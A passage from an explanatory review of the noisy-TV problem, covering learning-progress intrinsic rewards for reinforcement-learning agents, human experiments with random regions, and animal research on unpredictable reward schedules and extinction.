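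These are small tasks that don't require the agent to travel. They do show a way to measure progress with less computation, because the world model was a sequence model that learned from its context without weight updates. The agent still had to finish a run before it could compute the rewards.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

The method of Hou and colleagues, called Learning Progress Monitoring, uses two networks. The dynamics model predicts the next observation. The error model predicts how large the dynamics model's error would have been before its latest update. The method works as follows:

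1. The dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current one and the chosen action.
2. The agent sees the real observation and computes the logarithm of the mean squared error.
3. It stores this error, along with the observation and action that led to it, in a short queue of recent cases.
4. After a fixed number of steps, the dynamics model trains on past observations. The error model trains on the queue, whose errors came from the dynamics model as it was before this update.

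The reward at each step is

intrinsic reward = error model's prediction − log(mean squared error of the current dynamics model)

For the random pixel, the old and new errors are both 0.25, so the reward is zero. The false progress from the previous example does not arise, because the dynamics model has not yet trained on the observation used to measure its error.

The logarithm makes the reward depend on the proportional improvement. Each update that cuts the corridor's error by a tenth gives a reward of about 0.105, whether the error falls from 1 to 0.9 or from 0.001 to 0.0009. The agent could therefore spend a long time perfecting a model that is already good. In practice, a network's error eventually stops falling, and the reward then disappears.

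The error model has no record of errors in new places, so it has to extrapolate from places the agent has already visited. If it predicts a small error for a new room because the agent has only visited familiar ones, the large error on the first visit produces a negative reward.

Hou and colleagues link the reward to information gain with a theorem. It assumes that the noise is Gaussian and independent from one observation to the next, and that how well a model explains the data depends only on its mean squared error. Specifically, the log-likelihood of the data is −c × log(mean squared error) plus a constant, where c is positive. The model after the update must also fit the data at least as well as the average model under the updated beliefs, which the best-fitting model always does. Then

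intrinsic reward ≥ information gain / c

and, under a further condition, the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. For n one-number observations, c is n/2. With 20 observations, an information gain of 0.5 nats therefore guarantees a reward of at least 0.05.

Hou and colleagues call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but the inequality only sets a minimum for the reward. With c = 10, a reward of 0.3 is compatible with any information gain up to 3 nats, so a learner may gain less information in the place with the higher reward.

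A second theorem explains why the method compares the new error with an expected old error. A single earlier model might, by chance, fit the new data unusually well, which would make the reward negative even though the agent had learned something. The theorem avoids this by averaging over all the models the agent considered possible. The error model instead averages over recent observations of one model, so the mathematics supports the design only loosely.

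### Tests with digits, mazes and games

Hou and colleagues tested their reward, Learning Progress Monitoring, by repeating the digit test that Pathak and colleagues had used for ensemble disagreement. The reward was similar for predictable and random digits from the start and reached zero after about 150 steps. Variance subtraction took about 400 steps to reach zero and favoured the random digits for part of that time. EDT, which rewards distance from remembered observations, favoured the random digits throughout. The test suggests that an agent using Learning Progress Monitoring would not be attracted to noise, but it doesn't show that the agent would prefer something learnable.

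The maze test used three connected rooms with 2,176 places to visit, and the agents received no task reward. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels. In another, standing idle replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Over ten runs, Learning Progress Monitoring visited the most places in both noisy versions, averaging 1,434 with the wall and 1,340 with the photographs. In the maze without noise, EDT visited 1,276 places and Learning Progress Monitoring about 1,269. Learning Progress Monitoring did better with a noisy wall than without one, which suggests that chance differences between runs were large enough to affect the averages.

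In MountainCar, an agent drives an underpowered car in a valley. The researchers replaced the usual rewards with three reward points placed at random. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers. The researchers divided the possible positions and speeds into 100 cells, and the table shows the share of cells visited, averaged over five runs.

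| Intrinsic reward | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33% |
| EDT (distance from remembered states) | 82.2% | 53.5% | 35% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 39% |
| Variance subtraction | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60% |
| EME (distance between successive states) | 89.2% | 32.5% | 64% |
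| Inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 86% |

Learning Progress Monitoring lost the least coverage when noise was added, but four of the other methods covered more without noise. It beat the ensemble by six percentage points in the noisy version, but its own results had a standard deviation of almost 15, so five runs can't establish which of the two is better. The experiment also didn't include an agent without intrinsic reward for comparison. Freezing the car reduces driving time even if the random numbers don't attract the agent, so some of each drop may not be due to capture.

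The Atari tests covered six games, with task reward and with photographs, triggered by idle actions, as noise. Learning Progress Monitoring did best in four of them. With noise, its score fell by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, and rose by 0.3% in Ms. Pac-Man. EME was the strongest method in Space Invaders without noise but scored zero with it.

In Montezuma's Revenge, Learning Progress Monitoring began to score within 20 million steps, whereas random network distillation needed at least 40 million. The intrinsic reward had been fading, but it jumped when the agent entered a new area. This suggests that the difficulty with new places does not prevent the method from working.

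### Curiosity-Critic

A reward for progress on the current observation ignores what happens to the model's predictions elsewhere. Bhaskara and Wang therefore start from the total improvement across everything the agent has visited. Computing this directly would mean testing the model on its whole history after every update, but most of the terms cancel. If the error on one observation falls from 1 to 0.6 and then to 0.3, the improvements of 0.4 and 0.3 add up to the first error minus the last. If the agent doesn't discount future rewards, each visit therefore contributes

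current error − error on the same observation at the end of training

The agent cannot know the final error in advance, so Bhaskara and Wang replace it with the average error that would remain after unlimited training. This noise floor is 0.25 for the pixel and zero for the corridor. A small network called the critic learns to estimate it. After each update of the world model, the critic trains on the model's new error. The reward is the model's error before the update minus the critic's estimate.

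With a perfect critic, the pixel yields zero reward on average, and the corridor yields as much as it did under the raw-error reward, which is ten times what one-step improvement yields for the same visits. The critic's task is also easier than the world model's, because the critic only has to learn how hard something is to predict. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid world, where half the cells show 200 random pixels, the critic's estimate for the noisy cells came within 5% of the true value of 7.07 after 400 of the 35,000 steps.

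The table shows the share of the last 5,000 steps that each agent spent in the learnable half of the grid and the world model's final error there, averaged over five runs. The first agent received the true noise floor, which a real agent would not have.

| Intrinsic reward | Steps in the learnable half | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| Error minus the true noise floor | 95.3% | 1.74 |
| Curiosity-Critic, with a network | 70.9% | 1.86 |
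| Curiosity-Critic, with a lookup table | 32.0% | 1.91 |
| Random network distillation on position | 52.8% | 2.22 |
| None (random movement) | 42.6% | 2.35 |
| One-step improvement | 32.2% | 2.94 |
| Visit count | 58.7% | 5.59 |
| Random network distillation on pixels | 1.3% | 6.84 |
| Raw prediction error | 0% | 7.11 |

One-step improvement did worse than random movement in four of the five runs. It measures both errors on the same observation, so noisy cells can produce false progress, as the pixel does. Bhaskara and Wang found that a single update could reduce the error substantially on any cell, learnable or not. They also changed negative rewards to zero, which can turn fluctuation around zero into a positive average reward. For example, if a cell gives +0.1 and −0.1 equally often, its average rises from zero to 0.05.

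The grid's layout also favoured random movement. It had no walls, and the agents started on the noisy side, beside the boundary, so a random walk soon reached learnable cells. In a maze with long corridors, one-step improvement might well do better than random movement.

The critic does not fully correct the false progress, because it also trains on errors measured just after an update. For the pixel with updates of a tenth, the critic's estimate would settle at about 0.21 while the average error before each update was 0.26, so the reward would still average 0.05. The critic's advantage probably comes from averaging over many visits, which makes the reward steadier. The network version also applies what it learns in one cell to other cells in the same row or column. Its error fell below 3 after 13,400 steps, compared with 25,300 for the lookup table and 34,400 for one-step improvement.

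Time in the learnable half does not explain the ranking by itself, as the poor result for visit counts suggested. The agent with the lookup table spent less time there than the random agent and still ended with a lower error. The order of the visits may matter, since the world model trained on only one observation at a time and could have overwritten earlier learning. The experiment doesn't settle this, and Bhaskara and Wang have not yet tested the method beyond this grid.

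### What progress rewards do not prevent

A perfect measure of progress would stop noise from capturing the agent, but the agent might still keep learning useless facts, as with the 1,000 coins of unknown bias. *OMNI* (2023) argues that open-ended environments may contain infinitely many tasks that are learnable but uninteresting, and that selecting tasks by learning progress does not remove them. It proposes having large AI models judge which tasks are interesting. The learnable cells in Bhaskara and Wang's grid are a small-scale example, since they show shifted copies of one random pattern. An agent that memorised them all would model that half of the grid perfectly but learn nothing it could use elsewhere.

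Some experimental evidence suggests that learning progress and usefulness can differ. In *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards*, Li (2026) tested several methods for choosing actions whose consequences unfolded over time. A method that scored actions by learning progress picked the best one 19% of the time, compared with 47% for Li's own method and 20% for a version of Li's method trained on shuffled data. This shows that learning progress can be a poor guide to value, but it does not show how often that happens, because Li designed the tasks to include delayed and hidden consequences.

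An agent might also gain reward by forgetting. Suppose it has reduced the error in one corridor to 0.2, and the error climbs back to 0.6 while the agent trains in another. Relearning the first corridor then yields a reward of 0.4, but the model forgets the second in the meantime. The agent could alternate between them forever, receiving 0.4 each time, without improving its model overall. Bhaskara and Wang's original objective would prevent this, because it subtracts the increase in error in one corridor from the decrease in the other. Their practical reward does not, because it compares the current error with a fixed noise floor, so a forgotten corridor becomes rewarding again.

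So far this is only an argument. Bhaskara and Wang warn that older rewards can let earlier learning degrade, but their experiment does not measure forgetting separately. None of the tests described here recorded an agent trapped in such a cycle. Some relearning is also worthwhile, because it restores knowledge the agent would otherwise lose.

Progress rewards can also lead an agent to neglect tasks that are slow to start. If a corridor's error shrinks by only a thousandth per visit, the first visit gives a reward of 0.001, and the agent will visit an ordinary corridor 44 times before the reward there falls below that. If new ordinary corridors keep appearing, the agent may never return to the slow one. Progress this slow is also hard to detect. If individual errors vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, the agent would need about 20,000 independent before-and-after comparisons to reduce the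 uncertainty in their average to 0.001.

The worst case is a task with no visible progress at first, such as a rule that a network learns only after long training. Until then, the task yields the same reward as static. The formula implies that slow tasks will be neglected, but these experiments do not isolate that effect. Learning Progress Monitoring covered less of MountainCar than the ensemble when there was no noise, but many other differences between the methods could explain that. The sum proposed by Elmoznino and colleagues would help with observations that prove useful later in the same run, but not with learning that takes many runs.

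### How the designs compare

Resistance to noise matters less in environments with little noise. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards, including one for learning progress, without adding noise. Agents explored on intrinsic reward alone, and the researchers then measured how much this exploration helped the agents learn a task. Averaged over nine settings, exploring with simple prediction error gave a benefit equal to 17.7% of a fully trained agent's score, compared with 12.8% for inverse-dynamics features and 19.8% for ensemble disagreement. The best reward depended on the environment, the type of observation and the design of the world model.

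Noise changes the ranking considerably. *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) builds on ensemble disagreement by subtracting whatever earlier steps in the same planned path would already reveal. On three grid-world tasks with noise triggered by the agent's actions, only this method and ordinary ensemble disagreement still succeeded regularly. The other five rewards tested, including random network distillation and inverse-dynamics features, fell to almost no successes. In a puzzle with buttons, however, random network distillation kept most of its coverage despite the noise. In Keller and colleagues' noise-free comparison, the same refinement to ensemble disagreement brought a benefit of only 10.7%, well below that of the simpler ensemble.

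Joseph and colleagues describe ensembles as immune to this noise by construction, but earlier ensembles had failed when shown random photographs in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders. The newer ensembles may do better because they predict a compressed description of each observation. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) reports another promising result, using a reward based on which states tend to follow one another. Its agent covered an entire 256 × 256 grid despite a noisy region, but the experiment did not test rival methods under the same noise.

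No single experiment compares all these designs, and the noise differs between tests. The entries below therefore describe how each design did in its own tests and are not a ranking.

| Intrinsic reward | Resists state noise? | Resists action-triggered noise? | Cost | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | No | No | Lowest | Complete capture in a grid; pacing between two rooms in Montezuma's Revenge |
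| Inverse-dynamics features | Yes | No | Low; 1.09 times the training time without a bonus | Perfect score in a maze with static; 86% drop in MountainCar |
| Random network distillation | Only if the sights become familiar | Usually not | Low; one extra trained network | Strong in Montezuma's Revenge; captured by static in a grid |
| Visit counts and pseudo-counts | If there are few different pictures | If there are few different pictures | Low for exact counts; images need a density model | Mixed results in small grids |
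| Episodic reachability | Mostly | Partly | 1.84 times the training time without a bonus | 3D mazes, 30 runs each |
| Information gain from a Bayesian network | In theory | In theory | High; a distribution for every connection | Three control tasks, none with a noisy TV |
| Ensemble disagreement | Usually | Often, but not with photographs in two games | High; typically five models | Worked in grids and mazes; failed in Mario and Space Invaders |
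| Variance subtraction | After a delay | If well tuned | Low; one extra output | Worked in Mario; 60% drop in MountainCar |
| Hindsight explanation | Yes | Yes | Moderate; three networks | One maze and Montezuma's Revenge; single runs in other games |
| Temporal representations | Yes, in one test | Not tested | Moderate; learned representations of states and actions | One grid, without rival methods |
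| One-step improvement | Partly | Not tested in the grid | Low; one extra prediction per step | Worse than random movement in one grid |
| Progress from context | Not tested | Yes, in simple tasks | One large model trained in advance; rewards only after each run | Three tasks without movement |
| Learning Progress Monitoring | Yes | Yes | Moderate; one extra network | One maze, MountainCar and six Atari games |
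| Curiosity-Critic | Yes | Not tested | Low; one small extra network | One grid, five runs |

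## How people behave when part of the environment is random

In a 2025 experiment by Modirshanechi and colleagues, participants kept returning to a large random region that never paid anything, although they had already found a goal that did. This challenges what researchers have generally believed, that humans are not prone to the noisy-TV problem. Other experiments suggest that people notice whether they are learning, which should help protect them from noise. However, the tasks differed between experiments, and so did what the researchers told participants.

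### A short path and fifty random pictures

The environment had 61 states, each shown as a picture on a computer screen. Three were goal states. Each of the other 58 pictures had three grey disks below it, and clicking a disk brought up the next picture.

Six states formed a path to a goal. In each of them, one disk led a step forward and another led to one of two trap states, from which the participant had to go back to the start of the path. The third disk usually did nothing, but in the fourth state it led to one of 50 random states, all equally likely. In each random state, two disks led to another random state and the third led back to the path. This exit disk was always the same, so anyone who had noticed this could leave with one click. The shortest route to the goal took five or six clicks, depending on where the participant started.

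Participants didn't know this layout. The researchers showed them pictures of the three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, and asked them to find any goal five times. Each time participants found a goal, the episode ended and they earned that goal's value. The researchers also told them that they could not disclose whether the environment was deterministic or random.

In practice, each participant could reach only one of the goals. The last step of the path led there with near certainty, and the chance of reaching either of the others was about one in a hundred million. The value of the reachable goal was randomly set at 2, 3 or 4 francs, which divided participants into three groups.

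| Value of the reachable goal | Recruited | Did not finish | Removed for very long searches | Analysed | Most that further search seemed to offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 francs | 23 | 2 | 0 | 21 | 8 francs |
| 3 francs | 20 | 0 | 1 | 19 | 4 francs |
| 4 francs | 20 | 0 | 3 | 17 | Nothing |

The last column is for someone who finds the reachable goal in the first episode and the 4-franc goal in each of the other four. In the 2-franc group, that person would earn 18 francs instead of 10.

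### Returning to the random region

In the first episode, all participants had to explore. From the first half of this search to the second, the share of steps they spent in the trap states fell by about 14 percentage points, and the share they spent in the random region rose by about as much. They had learned to avoid the traps but were increasingly drawn to the random region, which was no more useful than the traps.

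From the second episode on, participants could go straight back to the goal they knew. When that goal was worth less, they searched longer and spent a larger share of their steps in the random region (both correlations were about −0.5). In the 2-franc group, the searches did not get shorter between the second and fifth episodes. The data favoured no trend over a trend by a factor of 3.7, which is modest evidence from 21 people. Some participants in the 4-franc group also kept entering the random region, although they had already found the best goal.

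Participants might have forgotten the way, so the researchers asked them afterwards to draw the connections between the pictures. At least 75% drew any given link on the path, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole path, so most knew the route fairly well. But the 4-franc group, which had the least reason to explore, drew the least accurate maps. Its average score was 0.44, compared with 0.56 in the 2-franc group, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Getting lost could therefore explain some of the 4-franc group's extra steps.

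The participants also behaved quite differently from a fully captured agent. *Even if suboptimal, novelty drives human exploration* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the median search took fewer than 100 clicks. Some simulated agents never left the random region, and the researchers stopped them after 3,000.

### Was it reasonable to keep searching?

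For the 2-franc group, further search seemed worthwhile. The wait averaged about 2.4 seconds per click, so 100 clicks took four minutes plus thinking time. Participants paid nothing to click, and they had been promised goals worth up to twice as much as the one they knew. Modirshanechi and colleagues agree that it was economically rational for this group to keep searching, but they object that participants spent too much of that search in the random region.

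The random region was a plausible place to look, since it contained 50 of the 58 ordinary pictures. Someone moving through it at random would need about 220 moves on average to see all 50, and after 100 moves would still have missed six or seven. Seeing every picture would not rule out a hidden goal. If one random move in a hundred led to a goal, a participant would have a 37% chance of missing it in 100 moves. It was therefore not foolish for a person to keep looking there if they had not yet worked out that the region led nowhere, though an ideal learner could have done so.

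Many people in the 2-franc group probably still had pictures to see and reasons to expect a better goal, so their behaviour is not a clear case of capture. The 4-franc group is a better test, since no goal was worth more than the one its members had found. But even they lost only time by exploring, because they would earn 20 francs in any case. Modirshanechi and colleagues acknowledge that a penalty for time or clicks could change the behaviour, and leave that to future experiments. Their results therefore can't show whether people would persist despite harm, as compulsion requires.

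The design may also have inflated the number of returns. The first disk a participant clicked in the fourth state became the entrance to the random region. This ensured that everyone visited the region at least once, but anyone with a habit of clicking a particular disk would tend to end up there again.

Removing people with very long searches could have had the opposite effect. The researchers excluded four participants who took more than three times their group's average number of clicks, reasoning that they were probably not paying attention. Three of the four were among the 20 people in the 4-franc group, who had already found the best goal. The limit was also strictest for this group, because its average search was the shortest. If these three spent their time in the random region, they could be the clearest cases of capture in the experiment. The number of clicks alone can't show whether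 they did that or were clicking without looking, in which case the researchers were right to remove them.

### What the best-fitting model shows

To find out what drove the search, Modirshanechi and colleagues fitted four learning models to the participants' clicks. Three combined the money with an intrinsic reward, either novelty, surprise or information gain. The fourth had no intrinsic reward and explored only because its initial expectation of finding money was high. The researchers fitted each model to two-thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest.

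Novelty gave the best predictions overall and in each of the three groups, followed by information gain. The novelty model correctly predicted more than 40% of clicks in the first episode and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% for guessing.

Novelty explains the persistence because this model measures how rare a state is relative to the others. Suppose someone spends 100 steps in the random region and another 100 on the path and in the traps. Each random picture then comes up about twice, and each of the eight other pictures about 12 times. After ten times as many steps, the counts are about 20 and 125, so the random pictures are still about six times rarer, whereas a bonus that depended only on the number of visits to a picture would have shrunk.

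The models that included an intrinsic reward had 27 adjustable parameters each, whether that reward was novelty, surprise or information gain, so the number of parameters doesn't explain why the novelty model performed best. Testing the models on new participants guards against overfitting, which is a concern with so many parameters and only 57 people. When the researchers generated artificial data from each model, their method always identified the model that had produced it.

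A more serious limitation is that the comparison can only pick the best of the four candidate models. Someone hunting for a promised goal picture would also favour unseen pictures, so a deliberate search could look much like a taste for novelty. The model without an intrinsic reward, which represents one kind of hopeful search, fitted worse, but people may search in other ways. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe their models as summaries of the data and say they cannot be confident that the novelty model reflects how participants actually think. They called novelty "the dominant drive" of exploration in the earlier version, but changed this to "a candidate driver" in the published paper.

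Predictions made without fitting gave the researchers some support. *Novelty drives human exploration even when it is suboptimal*, a 2023 conference poster, compares the 2-franc group with 500 simulated agents for each of the three intrinsic rewards. The participants persisted much as the novelty-seeking agents did, and unlike the other two kinds. The poster describes these simulations as predictions made before the data, but the researchers did not preregister the experiment, so there is no public record of which came first.

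People might rely on novelty because they can judge it by tracking how often each picture has appeared, which takes less effort than learning where every click leads. The earlier version of the paper suggests that saving effort this way may also make people more easily distracted by random things.

Modirshanechi and colleagues also compare the 4-franc participants to people who scroll endlessly through social media although they have better things to do. The experiment did not test this comparison, because it did not measure anyone's social media use. Its pictures had none of the entertainment or social contact that people may look for in a feed.

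### Experiments in which people follow their progress

People behaved differently when they could see how well they were learning. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) analysed data from 382 people who played an online game with four families of monsters. On each turn, a player chose a family, guessed which of two foods one of its members liked, and found out whether the guess was right. A monster's appearance determined its preference in three of the families, but in the fourth the preference was random, so practice could not improve the guesses.

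After 15 compulsory turns with each family, players had 250 more turns with families of their choice. The researchers told about half of them to learn as much as possible about all four families and to expect a test. The others could choose whatever they wanted. All players received one dollar regardless of how well they did.

| Family | Share of turns, told to learn | Share of turns, free to choose |
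|---|---|---|
| One feature decides | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| One feature decides, another distracts | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Two features decide together | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

The people told to learn spent about 92 turns on the random family, more than on any other. Those free to choose spent about 59 turns on it, close to the quarter of their turns expected if they had chosen at random. So free players neither favored the random family nor avoided it.

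Ten and colleagues then modelled each person's choices using the share of correct guesses in the last 15 turns with a family and the change in that share over those turns, which is a simple measure of learning progress. For more than 70% of people in each group, a model with both quantities fitted better than a model with either one alone. Among the players who preferred difficult families, those who followed progress chose the random family less than those who sought a high error rate. More of the progress-followers also mastered all three learnable families (64%, compared with 35% of the error-seekers).

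The difference in learning is good evidence that following progress is useful. The difference in choices is less informative because the researchers used those same choices to decide who was following progress. Fifteen guesses also give a very noisy measure of progress. For the random family, luck alone would typically change accuracy by about 26 percentage points, up or down, between the first seven guesses and the last eight. Someone relying on such a short record could easily mistake a lucky streak for progress, much as some artificial agents do.

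Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) removed the instruction to learn and any reward for correct guesses. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, they analysed 55 students playing a hiding game. Three characters hid behind a long hedge, and players chose one and tried to guess where it would reappear. They could switch characters at any time. One character's hiding places were widely scattered around a fairly stable spot. Another hid close to one spot, but that spot often changed, and the third character was in between.

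Players switched characters more often when their learning progress was low, and an increase of one standard deviation in progress reduced the rate of switching by about 12%. When choosing the next character, they favoured both novelty and expected progress. A one-standard-deviation advantage in novelty multiplied the odds that they chose a character by about 2.4, compared with 1.3 for expected progress, but the effect of novelty weakened as the game went on. Their errors did not fall for the character with the most scattered hiding places, which was also the character they liked least.

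This suggests that people tire of noise, although the evidence has gaps. The researchers measured progress as the change in a model's prediction error between turns, so a player who simply left after an unexpected result would seem to be following progress. The game also ended once any character had hidden 35 times, which limited how long anyone could stay with the noisy one. Because they were studying exploration, the researchers excluded four people who never switched characters, and this group would have included anyone captured by a single character.

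Later work supports the basic finding without settling how people calculate progress. In *Exploration in 4-year-old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) found that learning progress and novelty also guided 102 young children playing a similar game. In *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) argue that a formula Poli and colleagues promoted in a later review may be suboptimal, and that new experiments are needed to distinguish between possible versions. Their proposal counts losses in performance as progress, as well as gains. Because 15 guesses give a noisy measure of performance, this could make a random activity look rewarding, since lucky and unlucky streaks would no longer cancel out.

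*Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* reports that people approach uncertainty up to a point but avoid it when overall uncertainty is very high. Macaques showed a similar preference for moderate uncertainty, even without a reward, in *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*.

### How tasks and instructions may explain the difference

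In both the monster game and the picture environment, the people who spent the most time on something random had been given a reason to expect a result. In the monster game, participants who were told to learn about all four monster families, which implied that all four could be learned, spent about 33 more turns on the random family than those who were not. Chance decided who received this instruction, so it very probably caused the difference. In the picture environment, participants were told about a 4-franc goal, which implied that they could find it, and those whose reachable goal was worth least searched the random region most. Chance also decided the value of the reachable goal, but everyone heard about all three goals. The experiment therefore shows the effect of having a better goal to hope for, but it cannot show what people would do if nobody had mentioned one.

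The monster and hiding games also gave players more feedback, because they made a prediction on every turn and saw whether it was right. Someone stuck at 50% correct had fairly direct evidence that practice was not helping. Participants in the random region did not have to predict anything, so they could keep clicking without finding out that their predictions were not improving. They also saw 50 different pictures, which offered far more novelty than three characters or four families did.

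The hiding game suggests that novelty and learning progress may affect different decisions. Learning progress helped predict when people left a character. Novelty had no clear effect on leaving, but it strongly affected where people went next. In the random region, almost every click is a choice of where to go next, and there is no score to show when to leave. A person could therefore use both signals and still look like a novelty-seeker there. None of the models that Modirshanechi and colleagues compared used both signals, so their results do not rule this out.

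The earlier experiment by Xu and colleagues shows why seeking novelty is often sensible. Every click in their environment had a fixed result. Participants kept falling into the traps, so these soon became familiar, while the states near the goal stayed novel. Seeking novelty therefore led participants towards the goal before they had seen it. The best model based on novelty predicted 51% of clicks during the first search, compared with 46% for the best model based on surprise or uncertainty. When a random region is added to such an environment, seeking novelty leads people off the route to the goal.

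Xu and colleagues' participants also stopped exploring once they had found the goal. After the long first search, they needed fewer than 20 clicks in each of the next four episodes. The researchers had told them to find the shortest path to a single goal, so there was no better one to look for. When the researchers secretly swapped two pictures, participants needed about 68 clicks on average to find the goal again, then adapted to the change. Evidently, novelty does not always keep people exploring. The later experiment added both a random region and the prospect of better goals, so we cannot tell from comparing the two experiments how much each addition contributed to the persistence.

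People therefore seem prone to a mild form of the noisy-TV problem when a random source keeps showing them new things and they have some reason to expect a reward there. There is much less evidence that they keep returning once they know the source offers neither novelty nor reward. In a stricter test, researchers would truthfully tell participants that no better goal exists, show them all 50 pictures many times, and then charge them for every further click in the random region.

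## What unpredictable reward schedules do to animals

The random region in the picture experiment never paid anything. In most animal research on unpredictability, responding does pay, but the animal can't tell which response will bring the reward. Popular accounts often sum up this research by saying that unpredictable rewards are addictive, which runs together five different claims. They are that animals on an unpredictable schedule:

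- respond faster;
- prefer that schedule when they have a choice;
- keep responding longer after the rewards stop;
- find the cues that announce a reward more attractive;
- carry on despite punishment.

Only the last of these behaviors is compulsion, and an animal could show any of the others without being compulsive. A rat might press a lever very fast but stop after the first electric shock. To show that unpredictability is responsible, an experiment also needs a predictable schedule that requires the same average number of responses per reward, and not every experiment has one.

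### Response rate and preference

The evidence is fairly consistent that animals respond faster when rewards are unpredictable. In an experiment that Doyle and colleagues review, Lagorio and Winger let rhesus monkeys earn injections of cocaine, the opioid remifentanil or the anaesthetic ketamine. The monkeys responded faster and took more of each drug on random-ratio schedules than on fixed-ratio schedules. The differences were largest when each injection required many responses and contained little drug, and smaller for ketamine, a less effective reward.

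Part of the difference probably comes from the start of each run. On a fixed ratio of 100, a monkey that has just had an injection must respond 100 more times to get another, so it has little reason to resume quickly, whereas on a random ratio the next response might produce another injection.

Unpredictability alone does not make animals respond fast. In *Random interval schedule of reinforcement influences punishment resistance for cocaine in rats*, Jones, Spencer and colleagues (2024) trained rats to press a lever for cocaine, which arrived either after a random number of presses averaging 20 (random ratio) or for the first press after a random interval averaging 60 seconds (random interval). Both schedules are unpredictable, but the rats on the random ratio pressed more. Faster pressing earns more reward mainly on ratio schedules, so a high response rate can be a sensible reaction to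 the schedule and is poor evidence of capture by itself.

To measure preference, Doyle and colleagues gave monkeys two levers that delivered the same dose of cocaine, one on a fixed-ratio schedule and the other on a variable-ratio schedule with the same average.

| Average responses per injection | Monkeys that preferred the variable ratio |
|---|---|
| 30 | 2 of 4 |
| 100 | 5 of 7 |
| 200 | 6 of 6 |

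These are very small samples, and the step from 30 to 100 also involved lower doses and shorter waits between choices. But the trend fits an explanation that Doyle and colleagues find compelling, in which a reward loses value quickly over a short delay and more slowly after that:

value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

Suppose the amount is 100 and k is 0.1 per second. A reward that always takes 25 seconds to earn is worth about 29. If the reward comes immediately half the time and after 50 seconds the other half, it is worth (100 + 17) / 2, or about 58, although the average wait is the same. With an average wait of 100 seconds, the fixed reward is worth about 9 and the variable one about 52.

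On this account, the occasional quick reward attracts the monkeys, and the unpredictability is incidental. A schedule that strictly alternated short and long runs of responses should be just as attractive. Research with non-drug rewards supports this account. The preference for the variable schedule is strongest when that schedule sometimes delivers a reward after a single response, and it weakens as the shortest run gets closer to the number the fixed schedule requires.

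A preference for varying amounts is harder to explain by discounting. In the first of these experiments, all four monkeys preferred a lever whose dose varied to one that always gave the average of those doses. One monkey still preferred the varying lever when its average dose was lower than the fixed dose. Doyle and colleagues leave open whether discounting can account for these preferences.

Animals do not seem to like uncertainty in general. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (Heck, Quertemont and Anselme, 2026) reviews experiments with cues that only sometimes lead to a reward, and concludes that animals almost never choose an uncertain reward over a certain one. This may be compatible with the variable-ratio finding, because a monkey that keeps responding on a variable ratio always gets its injection eventually and sometimes gets it early, whereas an uncertain cue often leads to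 nothing.

### Why unpredictable schedules should slow extinction

Extinction is the gradual decline in responding after a response stops bringing rewards. An animal can't react to this change until it has some evidence of it, and the evidence arrives slowly when the rewards were unpredictable. An animal that keeps responding during this delay looks captured, even though it has little evidence yet that the rewards have stopped.

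On a random ratio of 20, each press has a 5% chance of reward, so the chance of n unrewarded presses in a row is 0.95ⁿ. Jones and colleagues examined more than 1,000 runs on this schedule, and the longest took 178 presses. On a fixed ratio of 20, every twentieth press is rewarded, so an animal that could count would know after 20 unrewarded presses that the rule had changed.

Suppose that when a losing streak begins, the animal gives a probability of 1% to the possibility that the rewards have stopped for good. Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change a probability, then gives for the random ratio

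probability that rewards have stopped = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.95ⁿ)

| Unrewarded presses in a row | Chance of such a streak on a working random ratio | Probability that rewards have stopped, random ratio of 20 | Probability that rewards have stopped, fixed ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 1.7% | 1% |
| 20 | 36% | 2.7% | 100% |
| 60 | 5% | 18% | 100% |
| 90 | 1% | 51% | 100% |
| 150 | 0.05% | 96% | 100% |

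An ideal reasoner would press about 90 times without a reward before concluding that the rewards had probably ended. Even then, each further press would have about half its original expected value, which may be worth the small effort. The initial guess matters surprisingly little. An animal that first put the chance that the rewards had ended at one in 10,000, instead of one in 100, would need only twice as many presses, about 180.

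Rats can't count exactly, but a rat whose count was off by up to five would still notice by the 25th press that a fixed ratio of 20 had ended. A hundred unrewarded presses are therefore a sign of capture on the fixed schedule but not on the random one. The same reasoning applies to time on an interval schedule. If random intervals average 60 seconds, about 5% of waits last at least three minutes.

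Rare rewards can slow extinction even when they are predictable. An animal trained on a fixed ratio of 200, where every 200th press is rewarded, routinely makes 150 presses without reward. Once rewards stop, it should therefore keep pressing longer than an animal trained on a random ratio of 20. Comparing occasional reward with reward for every response can't isolate the effect of unpredictability, because the schedules also differ in how rare the rewards are.

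Other explanations do not require the animal to infer anything about the schedule:

- **Frustration.** Missing an expected reward is frustrating. On an intermittent schedule, frustration has often come just before a reward, so the animal learns to keep going when it feels frustrated.
- **Memory of losing streaks.** The animal remembers that its recent responses failed. Because such memories have often preceded a reward, they become a signal to respond.
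- **Behavioural momentum.** Behaviour resists change more when the situation has delivered more reward. Taken alone, this predicts that occasional reward should produce less persistence than constant reward. Supporters add that animals used to constant reward notice a bigger change when it ends.

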